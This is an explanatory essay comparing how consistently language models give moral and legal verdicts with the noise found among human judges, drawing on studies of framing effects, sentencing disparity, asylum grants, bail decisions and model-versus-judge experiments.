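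Newer models may well be more consistent, but Madur's test was also easier. The models chose between two verdicts instead of five. Many of the scenarios were textbook problems, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, and all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Madur also gave the models ten pairs of paraphrases, and each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten pairs. Even a perfect score on ten pairs is compatible with a true flip rate as high as about 26%.

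Ten other dilemmas came in three versions that differed only in a personal characteristic, such as race, age or criminal record. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions of three of the ten dilemmas without reasoning, and of one with reasoning. Here too, whether the verdict should stay the same depends on what changed. Race has no bearing on most dilemmas, but a criminal record could matter in a dilemma about whom to trust.

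### "Should" and "should not"

*Syntactic Framing Fragility*, by Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun (2026), found the largest effects of wording. The study gave 23 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal for each. Every proposal had four versions, and each version was sampled 30 times. In one dilemma, a repairman's family can't afford surgery that may save their daughter from permanent disability, and he has worked at a business that would be easy to break into at night.

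The four proposals about the robbery are below, with invented answers from a single model.

| Proposal | Runs that agree | Rate counted as endorsing robbery |
|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store to pay for the surgery | 3 of 30 | 0.10 |
| They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery | 21 of 30 | 0.30 |
| They should save their daughter, even if they must rob the store | 12 of 30 | 0.40 |
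| They should not save their daughter if they must rob the store | 6 of 30 | 0.80 |

For the two negative proposals, Elkins and Chun count disagreement as support for the robbery. The model agreed 21 times that the family should not rob the store, so the other 9 runs count as endorsements. If $P_f$ is the endorsement rate for version $f$, their Syntactic Variation Index is

$$\text{SVI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

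The index here is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. An index of 0 means the endorsement rate was the same for every version, and an index of 1 means it was 0% for one version and 100% for another.

The index averaged 0.52 over all models and dilemmas. Sampling alone can't produce an average that high, because a model that endorsed the action half the time under every version would have an index of about 0.19 over four sets of 30 runs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Eight small open models averaged 0.81, while the commercial models averaged 0.36.

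OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, got the highest possible score, 1.00. A model that answered "disagree" to everything would get the same score, because it would appear to reject the robbery in the positive versions and endorse it in the negative ones. Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models react to words such as "rob the store" and miss the "not". On average, these models agreed with "should" proposals 29% of the time and with "should not" proposals 20% of the time. Either missing the "not" or a habit of disagreeing would produce similar rates for the two.

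A more basic problem is that the four proposals may not be equivalent. "They should do it" and "they should not do it" can both be false, because an act can be permitted without being required. Someone who thinks this of the act in question will disagree with both proposals and get an index of 1, the worst possible score, despite being consistent.

Few people would call robbing a store optional, but it is natural to see some of the other dilemmas that way. For example, many people would accept either choice in the dilemma between personal values and income. That dilemma had a high index, while one about a patient's confidentiality, where the duty is clearer, scored near zero. This pattern fits the idea that some of the apparent inconsistency reflects a judgment that either choice is permissible. The last two proposals also add the fact that robbery is the only way to save the daughter, whereas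 the first two leave open whether the family could find the money elsewhere. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their versions may differ in what they imply, but still treat them as logically equivalent.

### Testing whether two refusals are a habit

A model that answers "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" may have a neutral view, or it may favour the word "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by repeating the questions with the answers labelled A and B, in both orders. A model with a neutral view should still reject both statements when the word "no" is gone. The test collected 1.35 million answers from ten leading models on 20 dilemmas.

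With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a given course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Most of the gap came from the word itself, and the rest came from the order of the options. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject both statements, so its earlier rejection of both mostly reflected a bias towards the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna's yes-or-no answers looked balanced, but with neutral labels it favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A test that only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have missed this bias.

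A model's opening "yes" or "no" can change while its verdict stays the same. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) asked eight models about moral stories in six languages, using both plain questions and negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" After negative questions, the opening "yes" or "no", read in the usual way, conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% after plain questions. The judgments in the full sentences closely matched those the models gave when they could answer freely. People's answers can be ambiguous in the same way, since an English speaker who doesn't agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no".

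"Disagree" is clearer than "no", but when a model disagrees with "they should not rob the store", we still can't tell whether it thinks the robbery is right or merely excusable. The models in Elkins and Chun's study wrote a paragraph of reasons with every decision, but the index doesn't include those reasons. Reading them, or offering "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" as answers, would show how much of the 0.52 is real inconsistency.

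## How inconsistent human judges are

Two judges who read the same file can reach opposite decisions, and so can one judge on two different days. Running a model again is like asking the same judge twice, and switching from Claude to Gemini is like asking another judge. Nearly all the evidence from courts compares different judges, and most of it comes from sentencing, bail and asylum cases, where the law gives judges a lot of discretion.

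### Three kinds of noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should agree. One kind, level noise, is variation in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they rank cases, as when one judge is hard on robbers and another on fraudsters. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions on the same case at different times.

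Suppose three judges sentence the same robber and the same fraudster in March, forget doing so, and sentence them again in September. The table gives hypothetical sentences in years.

| Judge | Robbery, March | Robbery, September | Fraud, March | Fraud, September | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The last column shows level noise, because C is on average twice as severe as A. B and C show pattern noise, because B punishes the robbery three times as heavily as the fraud, while C punishes the fraud more. Only A shows occasion noise, by changing a sentence between March and September.

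The three parts add up, much like the sampling and wording parts of a model's variance:

$$\text{total noise} = \text{level} + \text{pattern} + \text{occasion}$$

The robbery sentences average 7 years and the fraud sentences 5, and the mean squared distance from those averages is 6.67. The judges average 4, 6 and 8 years, and their differences from the overall average of 6 contribute 2.67. B's and C's sentences each differ by 2 years from what the judge's general severity would predict for the case, which contributes another 2.67. A's changes of mind contribute the remaining 1.33, a fifth of the total.

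If the judges had sentenced only in March, Judge A's sentences of 7 years for the robbery and 1 year for the fraud would have looked like a settled opinion about the two crimes. Researchers can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise unless judges sentence the same cases more than once, and in the best-known experiments they didn't.

### Many judges, one file

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) compared the sentences that fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont gave in response to the same case files. The judges received five files a week for six weeks in the spring of 1974. Twenty of the files were real reports on convicted defendants, with the names changed, chosen to be typical of those courts. The sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine in an extortion case, and from 5 to 18 years in a bank robbery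 case.

The judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison on 16 of the 20 files. They still disagreed on 12 files after the five harshest and five mildest sentences on each were left out. On eight files, at least twelve judges chose prison and at least twelve did not. Based on the published tables, two judges picked at random would have disagreed about prison on between 22% and 32% of the files. This is the human figure most comparable to disagreement between two of a model's verdicts, because it concerns a yes-or-no choice rather than a number of years.

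Experience did not make the judges agree more. Judges in one district had for years discussed their sentences with two colleagues before passing them, but when they sentenced these files alone, they disagreed about as widely as the other judges.

Partridge and Eldridge also could not explain the spread by sorting judges into harsh and lenient. They ranked the 50 judges by severity in each of 13 cases, and 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and the ten most lenient in at least one other. Only three of the 50 were consistently at one end. Ranks somewhat exaggerate how much a judge's severity varied between cases, since in a case where most judges gave two or three years' probation, one extra year moves a judge up many places. Even so, level noise, the differences in judges' average severity, clearly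 accounted for the smaller part of the spread.

Partridge and Eldridge point out that each judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all 13 sentences. But the same ranks could also have come from judges who would have sentenced differently a week later. The study defined disparity as differences between judges and left out changes within one judge, so we can't tell from it which is true.

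For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country and asked them to sentence offenders in 16 invented cases. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the crime, the offender's record and the sum of money involved. The main analysis covered 208 of the judges, whose prison sentences averaged seven years.

| Source of the variance | Length of prison term | Whether to imprison |
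|---|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% | 37% |
| The judge's general severity | 21% | 10% |
| Interactions, mainly judges reacting differently to particular cases | 34% | 53% |

These shares can be converted into years using the paper's figures. Judges' average sentences had a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. Individual sentences typically differed by another 3.5 years from what the case and the judge's general severity would predict. Combined, these differences give a standard deviation of about 4.3 years, on an average sentence of seven years.

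Clancy and colleagues call the disparity over whether to imprison "modest" because general severity explained only 10% of it. That reading leaves out the 53% in the bottom row. If all of that 53% came from judges, two judges would have disagreed about prison in as many as 32% of the cases, the top of the range from 1974.

Much of the disagreement came from the judges' opinions. The largest interaction, 11.7 of the 34 percentage points for prison terms, came from differing views of how bank robbery compares with fraud. The judges also gave different answers when asked what they wanted a sentence to achieve for the same offender. In 12 of the 16 cases, no one purpose, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, had majority support. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms. A judge who sentences this way has reasons for the result, but the defendant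 doesn't choose which judge's reasons apply.

A smaller survey had found the same thing for minor crimes. In 1977, William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges in Virginia five short cases. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison.

All these judges knew that nobody would serve the sentences, so some may have skimmed the files and looked inconsistent through lack of effort. Partridge and Eldridge took this worry seriously, partly because a few of the sentences they received were unlawful. They looked separately at judges with at least five years' experience sentencing familiar kinds of crime, who should have needed less thought to give their usual sentence, and the spread was about the same. The experiment also removed one source of real disparity, since in practice different probation officers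 would have written up similar defendants differently.

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026), which presents research by Uhl, a Cambridge doctoral student, addresses the problem of effort more directly. It uses an exam for early-career judges in Poland, who had 390 minutes for a sentencing task that affected their careers. The University of Cambridge calls judges' answers to hypothetical cases "cheap talk" and, in its account of the exam results, likens criminal punishment to roulette. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't fully explain the earlier findings.

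### Cases assigned at random

Courts almost never have two judges decide the same case separately, but many assign cases at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge in a court should then receive a similar mix, so a large difference in their results must come mostly from the judges.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, applied this reasoning to US asylum decisions. Their data included 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If the two judges' applicants were alike, at least 83% of them would have had a different result before the other judge.

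Those two were the extremes of a large court, but the other judges also varied widely. Half of the Miami judges granted Colombians' claims at a rate more than 50% above or below the court's average. If the average were 40%, for example, these judges would have granted fewer than 20% or more than 60% of claims.

The same study covered 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who hear many claims before a judge does. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that grant rates were related to the judge's gender and previous career and to the quality of the applicant's lawyer. *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, also found significant variation between immigration courts and between judges.

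Comparing averages in this way tends to understate how much the judge matters, because pattern noise cancels out. In the invented court above, Judge B gave 9 years for the robbery and 3 for the fraud. A colleague who gave 3 years for the robbery and 9 for the fraud would have the same average. A study of averages would find no disparity between them, even though every defendant's sentence would depend on which judge heard the case.

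In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared how judges in Cook County, Illinois, treated Black and white defendants in felony cases assigned at random. The gap between the two groups' imprisonment rates varied between judges by more than chance would produce, but the gap in sentence length did not. Differences between the defendants can't easily explain the variation in the imprisonment gap, because random assignment gave the judges similar defendants.

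### What sentencing guidelines did

In 1984, Congress responded to the evidence on sentencing by setting up a commission to write guidelines. From 1987, the guidelines required federal judges, in ordinary cases, to choose a sentence within a fairly narrow range set for each combination of offence and criminal record.

Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback used random assignment to compare judges before and after the change and found that the guidelines significantly reduced the differences in their average sentences. According to an estimate that Kahneman and colleagues cite, the average sentences of two typical judges with similar cases differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, and by 11%, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993.

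That is a real but limited improvement, and it concerns only level noise, which made up less than half of the disagreement in the experiments with identical files. The guidelines may well have reduced pattern noise too, since they set how much more severely a robbery should be punished than a fraud, but nobody seems to have repeated the 1974 or 1981 experiment under them.

In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of mandatory. The legal scholar Crystal Yang studied nearly 400,000 federal defendants and found that a harsh judge imposed 2.8 months more than an average one under the mandatory guidelines, and that this gap roughly doubled after the change. The increase is good evidence that the mandatory rules had been limiting the differences between judges. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing* covered more than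 370,000 cases from the 2007 to 2011 fiscal years and found that judges in the same district often gave very different typical sentences for similar kinds of case.

### The same judge on another day

The most famous evidence of occasion noise comes from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported on 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, whose two daily meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

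Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that the order of the hearings was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected that the original analysis had counted postponed cases as refusals.

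Lawyers can't account for the whole drop. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one did not, these rates would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, not from 65% to almost nothing. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect remained when they controlled for representation. But in 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will have mostly refusals at the end of a session, even if the judge isn't tired. The drop is therefore poor evidence of how much hunger or tiredness changes a ruling.

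Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan compared sentences in Louisiana juvenile cases from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. In the week after the team lost a game it had been expected to win, judges gave sentences about 35 days longer, a difference that court schedules can't explain. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. The increase came from judges who had earned their bachelor's degrees at the university, and it fell mainly on Black defendants.

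The football results were unrelated to the cases, and the link to the judges' own university makes coincidence less likely. But strong teams seldom lose to weak ones, so the estimate depends on a small number of weeks. Like the parole study, this one measures the average effect of a single influence. A judge's sentences could vary from day to day for many other reasons, and an average over many defendants would not show that variation.

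Measuring a judge's full inconsistency requires giving the same judge the same case twice, which researchers have rarely done. Judges are busy, and one who remembers the first answer may repeat it, whereas a model in a new chat has no record of its earlier answer. The clearest such test is in *Sentencing Disparity* (McFatter, 1986). Nine state judges, six from Louisiana and three from Texas, sentenced the same offenders for 13 crimes on two occasions. For most of the crimes, the disparity came mainly from judges disagreeing with their own earlier sentences, and less from consistent differences between judges.

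If that held for judges in general, much of the shifting of ranks in 1974 would be occasion noise rather than principled disagreement. That explanation fits the 1981 survey less well, because over half of the judge-by-case variation there followed recognisable features such as the type of crime. Kahneman and colleagues also believe that stable differences between people usually outweigh occasion noise. McFatter's nine judges are too few to settle the matter, and their sentences were hypothetical and had no consequences, so some of the changes may reflect a lack of attention. No larger test of judges appears to have replaced McFatter's, so there is almost no data on how much judges' sentences change when they see the same case again, which is the human counterpart of resampling a model's verdicts.

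### Bail decisions in Houston

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tried to make up for the lack of repeated decisions by matching similar cases. They used 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a short hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant on a promise to return to court or required money first.

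For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about a few facts, such as age, earlier warrants and the type of charge, reproduced at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions. But the rules differed from one magistrate to the next. For defendants aged 24 or under, the rules for two magistrates predicted opposite results 94% of the time. This is an unusually clear example of pattern noise, although it compares predictions rather than two real rulings on the same person.

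Manchanda and colleagues measured consistency by comparing a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They report that similar cases had the same result 76% of the time with the same magistrate and about 55% with a different one. The 76% may be a little high, since their chart's caption gives around 60 to 70% for most magistrates.

These figures are not rates of agreement on identical cases. Two assaults on a family member can match on every recorded fact and still differ in how badly the victim was hurt, and the paper describes a pair that was decided differently for that reason. Imperfect matches make magistrates look less consistent than they are. The data cleaning is bound to make them look more consistent, because Manchanda and colleagues removed the 18% of decisions that no good simple rule for the magistrate could predict. They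 did read the records of 100 of these cases, and traced all of them to errors or missing information.

The baseline is also doubtful. The paper compares both figures with the 50% agreement expected from random guessing, but the magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases. At that rate, two unrelated decisions would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.52 for the 76% figure with a 50% baseline, but only 0.17 with a 71% baseline. The 55% figure would be worse than chance, which makes little sense unless the matched cases included far more releases than the full set.

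The gap of about 20 points between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because imperfect matching affects both. The gap is good evidence that a defendant's chances in Houston depend on which magistrate is on duty. It is still unknown how often one of those magistrates would reverse their own decision if they heard the same case again.

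## Models and judges deciding the same cases

Several research groups have given language models the same case files that judges decided in experiments. They usually find the models more consistent, but most of them run one model many times and compare its verdicts with those of many judges. This compares the model's version of occasion noise, the variation in its verdicts when it is given the same case again, with the differences between judges. The equivalent of those differences is the differences between models.

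In the invented court described earlier, Judge B never changed a sentence and so was more consistent than the court as a whole. The same is true of any consistent judge on a court whose judges disagree. A model that is more consistent than a group of judges may therefore be no more consistent than most of the judges in it.

If a single model with a fixed prompt decided every case in a court, the verdict in a given case would no longer depend on which judge was sitting and would vary only between runs of the model. If each judge or litigant chose their own model, differences between models would replace differences between judges.

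### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each decided a simulated appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The main question was whether the law required proof that the support was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the experiment, varied the earlier ruling given to the judges and the description of the defendant. The ruling favoured either affirming or reversing the conviction. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

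Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o with 25 different seeds in each of the four conditions. The table shows how often the model and the judges affirmed the conviction, and the chance that two runs or two judges would disagree. The judges' counts, and the model's counts in the last two rows, were calculated from differences in rates that the paper reports.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o affirmed | Judges affirmed | Two runs disagree | Two judges disagree |
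|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 25 of 25 | 4 of 10 | 0% | 53% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 24 of 25 | 7 of 7 | 8% | 0% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 20 of 25 | 5 of 6 | 33% | 33% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 18 of 25 | 7 of 8 | 42% | 25% |

The model's whole advantage in consistency comes from the first row, where precedent favoured the prosecution and sympathy favoured the defendant. Six of the ten judges reversed the conviction, and GPT-4o never did. Where precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o contradicted itself at least as often as the judges contradicted each other. The human figures are very rough, since one different vote in the third row would have changed 33% to either 0% or 53%. They are too rough to show that the model was less consistent than the judges when precedent favoured reversal, but they don't support the idea that it was more consistent in general.

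Three judges recorded a reversal after writing reasons that pointed to affirming. Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes before the analysis, so the judges' figures also leave out these errors. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's answers, but they note that the judges had only an hour.

The paper warns that the comparison with people is "not apples to apples". Judges differ in experience and outlook, whereas the 25 runs differ only in their random draws. The significance tests therefore apply to the stability of one model, not to a population of independent decision-makers. The seeds also did not make the runs repeatable. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed, compared with about 20 expected from the rates in the table if the seeds had no effect.

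The researchers also set the model's temperature, which partly controls how much its answers vary. They chose 0.7 because they wanted to reflect the natural variability of judges and expected a very low setting to return the same result each time. GPT-4o's results were not significantly different at 0.3 or 1. But GPT-4.1 tended to decide against precedent at 0.7 and followed it at 1.

GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling because the full texts were too long for it. Some newer models could take the full texts, and at least one seems to have been much steadier. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of affirming differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 percentage points, depending on the temperature, while a model that followed precedent every time would differ by 58.

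Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm. It answered 18 in three conditions and 17 in the fourth, although the share of real judges who affirmed ranged from 40% to 100%. Neither the variation in the model's own decisions nor its predictions gave a usable estimate of how much judges disagree.

### Which state's law?

A more ordinary case produced a much wider gap. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes a woman who is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. Her pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000. Nebraska law would award her all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other.

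Which law applies depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who wrote the case, took this to mean the state where both people lived. They gave the case to 61 federal judges, and 52% chose the law that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct.

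GPT-5 chose that law in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case. If its chance of choosing differently was the same in every version, that chance was below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. It ran at temperature 1, the only setting OpenAI allows for it, so a recent model can return very stable legal verdicts even with sampling on. The original experiment had already been published, so GPT-5's training data could have included it, but GPT-5 couldn't name the source when asked and several times credited it to Cass Sunstein.

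The judges' 52% combines results under two legal standards. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota standard, and 22 of them (46%) chose the "correct" law. The other 13 had Wyoming's firm rule, and 10 of them (77%) did so. Two of the remaining three invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. The standard tells judges to consider the place of the injury as well as the parties' home state, and the materials allow other reasons for departing from the law of the home state. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. If that is a legitimate reading, part of the 46% reflects disagreement between judges rather than error.

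Two judges who applied the South Dakota standard to an accident in the same state would have chosen different laws 40 to 48% of the time, whereas two runs of GPT-5 never did. Some of the judges' disagreement came from mistakes. In the versions where both people lived in Kansas, 17 judges wrongly chose Nebraska law, and nine of them treated the two as living in different states because the driver had moved after the accident.

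Some of it may also have come from a preference the judges shared, which would be bias rather than noise. The judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, 69% of the time, although it was the designers' answer for only 54% of them. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges wanted the victim to receive full compensation, but the sample is too small to establish this.

Posner and Saran say they wanted the model's average response, not 200 simulated judges. They also tried seven other models, as the table shows.

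| Model | Runs that chose the designers' answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Only two of the eight AI models applied the rules in this case consistently and without error, although *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says that AI models applied them "with complete consistency and without mistake".

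These percentages measure agreement with the designers' answer, not consistency across runs. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. GPT-4o made errors only when the case was in South Dakota and both people lived in Kansas. It made 21 errors there, out of 50 runs if it had as many as GPT-5. Its 90% average therefore combines unanimous verdicts in most versions with a nearly even split in one setting.

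### Is the average judge right?

Criminal sentencing, unlike a choice between two laws, usually has no answer that a study's designer can mark as correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study in *Justice Quarterly*, compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

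The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and calls the judges' average a conservative benchmark. But a model can do well on this benchmark merely by being consistent. Let $\mu$ be the judges' average sentence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their sentences. The judges' mean squared distance from their own average is $\sigma^2$. For a model that always gives the sentence $m$, the figure is $(m-\mu)^2$, so the model beats the judges whenever

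$$|m-\mu| < \sigma$$

Any steady model within one standard deviation of the average would pass, and the more the judges disagree, the easier the test becomes.

A model that passes need not be closer than the judges to every plausible correct answer, although the study argues that it is. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always gives 8 years differs from it by only 2, so it counts as more accurate. The model is closer to the right sentence than the average judge is if that sentence is 6 years or more, but if it is 4 years, the model is off by 4 and the judges are off by an average of 2.8.

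The average of many judges is a good guide when they are aiming for the same sentence and their errors differ in direction, because the errors then cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. In the accident case, 17 of the 23 judges who should have chosen Kansas law under the South Dakota standard chose Nebraska law. GPT-5 was right in all of its runs under those conditions by the designers' benchmark, but it would be wrong in all of them if the majority of judges were the benchmark.

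Matching the judges' rates is also a poor test. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 came closest to the judges, with an average gap of 7 percentage points. But to match the 40% of judges who affirmed in the first condition, a model has to affirm in 40% of its runs. Each of the ten judges may have been quite sure of their verdict, but the model would reproduce their disagreement by varying its verdict at random from run to run.

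*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a smaller study of real cases, reports significant consistency across repeated runs of one model and, separately, between models. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' actual sentences and were similar in severity. This is better evidence that models can follow sentencing practice, although each actual sentence also reflects which judge heard the case.

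### One instruction, many verdicts

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report the largest direct comparison of noise, covering about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result, as did laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than people's.

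People weighed the rule against fairness, but the models mostly ignored fairness when the prompt told them to follow the law, and mostly ignored the rule when it told them to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

Suppose a tenant pays the rent a day late because of a bank failure, and the lease lets the landlord evict for any late payment. A model might rule for the landlord every time it is told to follow the law, and for the tenant every time it is told to do justice. Repeating either prompt would then show no variation. But if half of all users chose each instruction, two users picked at random would get opposite verdicts half the time. Human judges each decide how much weight to give fairness, while for these models that is largely decided by whoever writes the prompt.

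An instruction to follow the law is a good reason to follow it, so this difference is not arbitrary in itself. But the difference limits what low noise can show. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, lists consistency as only one of five standards for such decisions, along with accuracy, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

### The choice of model

On the accident case under Wyoming's rule, GPT-5 always gave one verdict and GPT-4.1 always gave the opposite one, though both models come from the same company.

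Rizner and Matthew Krzus found a gap nearly as wide between models from different companies. They asked five models for advice on what lawyers call efficient breach. A supplier who has promised goods to one buyer may get a better offer from another, good enough to come out ahead even after compensating the first buyer in full. Some legal theorists see nothing wrong with breaking the contract then, because they regard a contract as an option to perform or pay, while others regard it as a promise that the supplier ought to keep.

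Across 158,388 decisions, the models split in a similar way. When the prompt gave them no special role, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. At those rates, two people who both asked Claude would get opposite advice less than 8% of the time, compared with 96% if one of them asked GPT-5 instead.

Each model correctly calculated that breach became worthwhile at about $2,001, so Rizner suggests that their advice may have differed because the companies built in different norms. The advice also changed with the prompt. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of advising breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. A clause that set the damages in advance raised the rate by an average of 8.9 points, perhaps because it made breach look like an option the parties had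 already priced. Psychologists have found the same reaction in people.

These rates are precise because they come from many decisions, but the decisions all concern one question, which legal theorists also disagree about. The 96-point gap therefore doesn't show how often models disagree about contracts in general.

### When models agree more than people do

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, found nearly the opposite when they asked about missing contract terms. They hid a clause in real contracts and described a dispute that the clause would settle. In one dispute, a performer is injured and a show is cancelled, and the question is whether the booking agency still earns its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency did unless it had been grossly negligent. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible answers.

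For three such contracts, 465 laypeople chose correctly 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six leading models, run 20 times each, averaged 88%. The models' answers also varied less than people's, although individual models' scores ranged from 70% to 100%.

Arbel and Hoffman then gave the six models 119 recent commercial contracts, each with four possible answers. The models were right 87% of the time, and all six were right on 87 contracts. If their errors had been unrelated, all six would have been right on only about 53. All six were wrong on five contracts, though unrelated errors would almost never produce even one such case. On two of those five, they all chose the same wrong answer.

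Shared expectations explain much of this pattern. When the hidden clause was the usual one for its type of contract, the models were right 93.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% when it reversed the usual term. They scored 68% even without seeing the three original contracts. Models trained on similar contracts will tend to guess the same standard term, and they will make the same mistake when the parties agreed to something unusual.

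One follow-up question asked what price a bottle manufacturer could charge for surplus stock. The hidden clause let the manufacturer choose between two prices. The models answered incorrectly in all 84 runs, and in 81 of them they picked the ordinary contract price, which appeared elsewhere in the document. People did much better.

The two contract studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of question. A hidden clause has a fixed wording, and the rest of the document contains evidence about it. The question of whether a supplier should break a promise for profit has no such fixed answer, so a model's advice depends on the values it applies. Even in the breach study, the models agreed on the part that had a correct answer, the $2,001 threshold. The two studies also used different models. Arbel and Hoffman used later versions from the same three companies, plus models from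 other developers. Newer models may agree more, and only a test that put both kinds of question to the same models could rule that out.

The difference affects how much weight to give agreement between models. All six models gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts, and 87 of those answers were correct, so agreement was a very good sign of accuracy when there was a clause to check the answer against. The breach question has no such check, and a panel's advice would depend on which companies' models it included.

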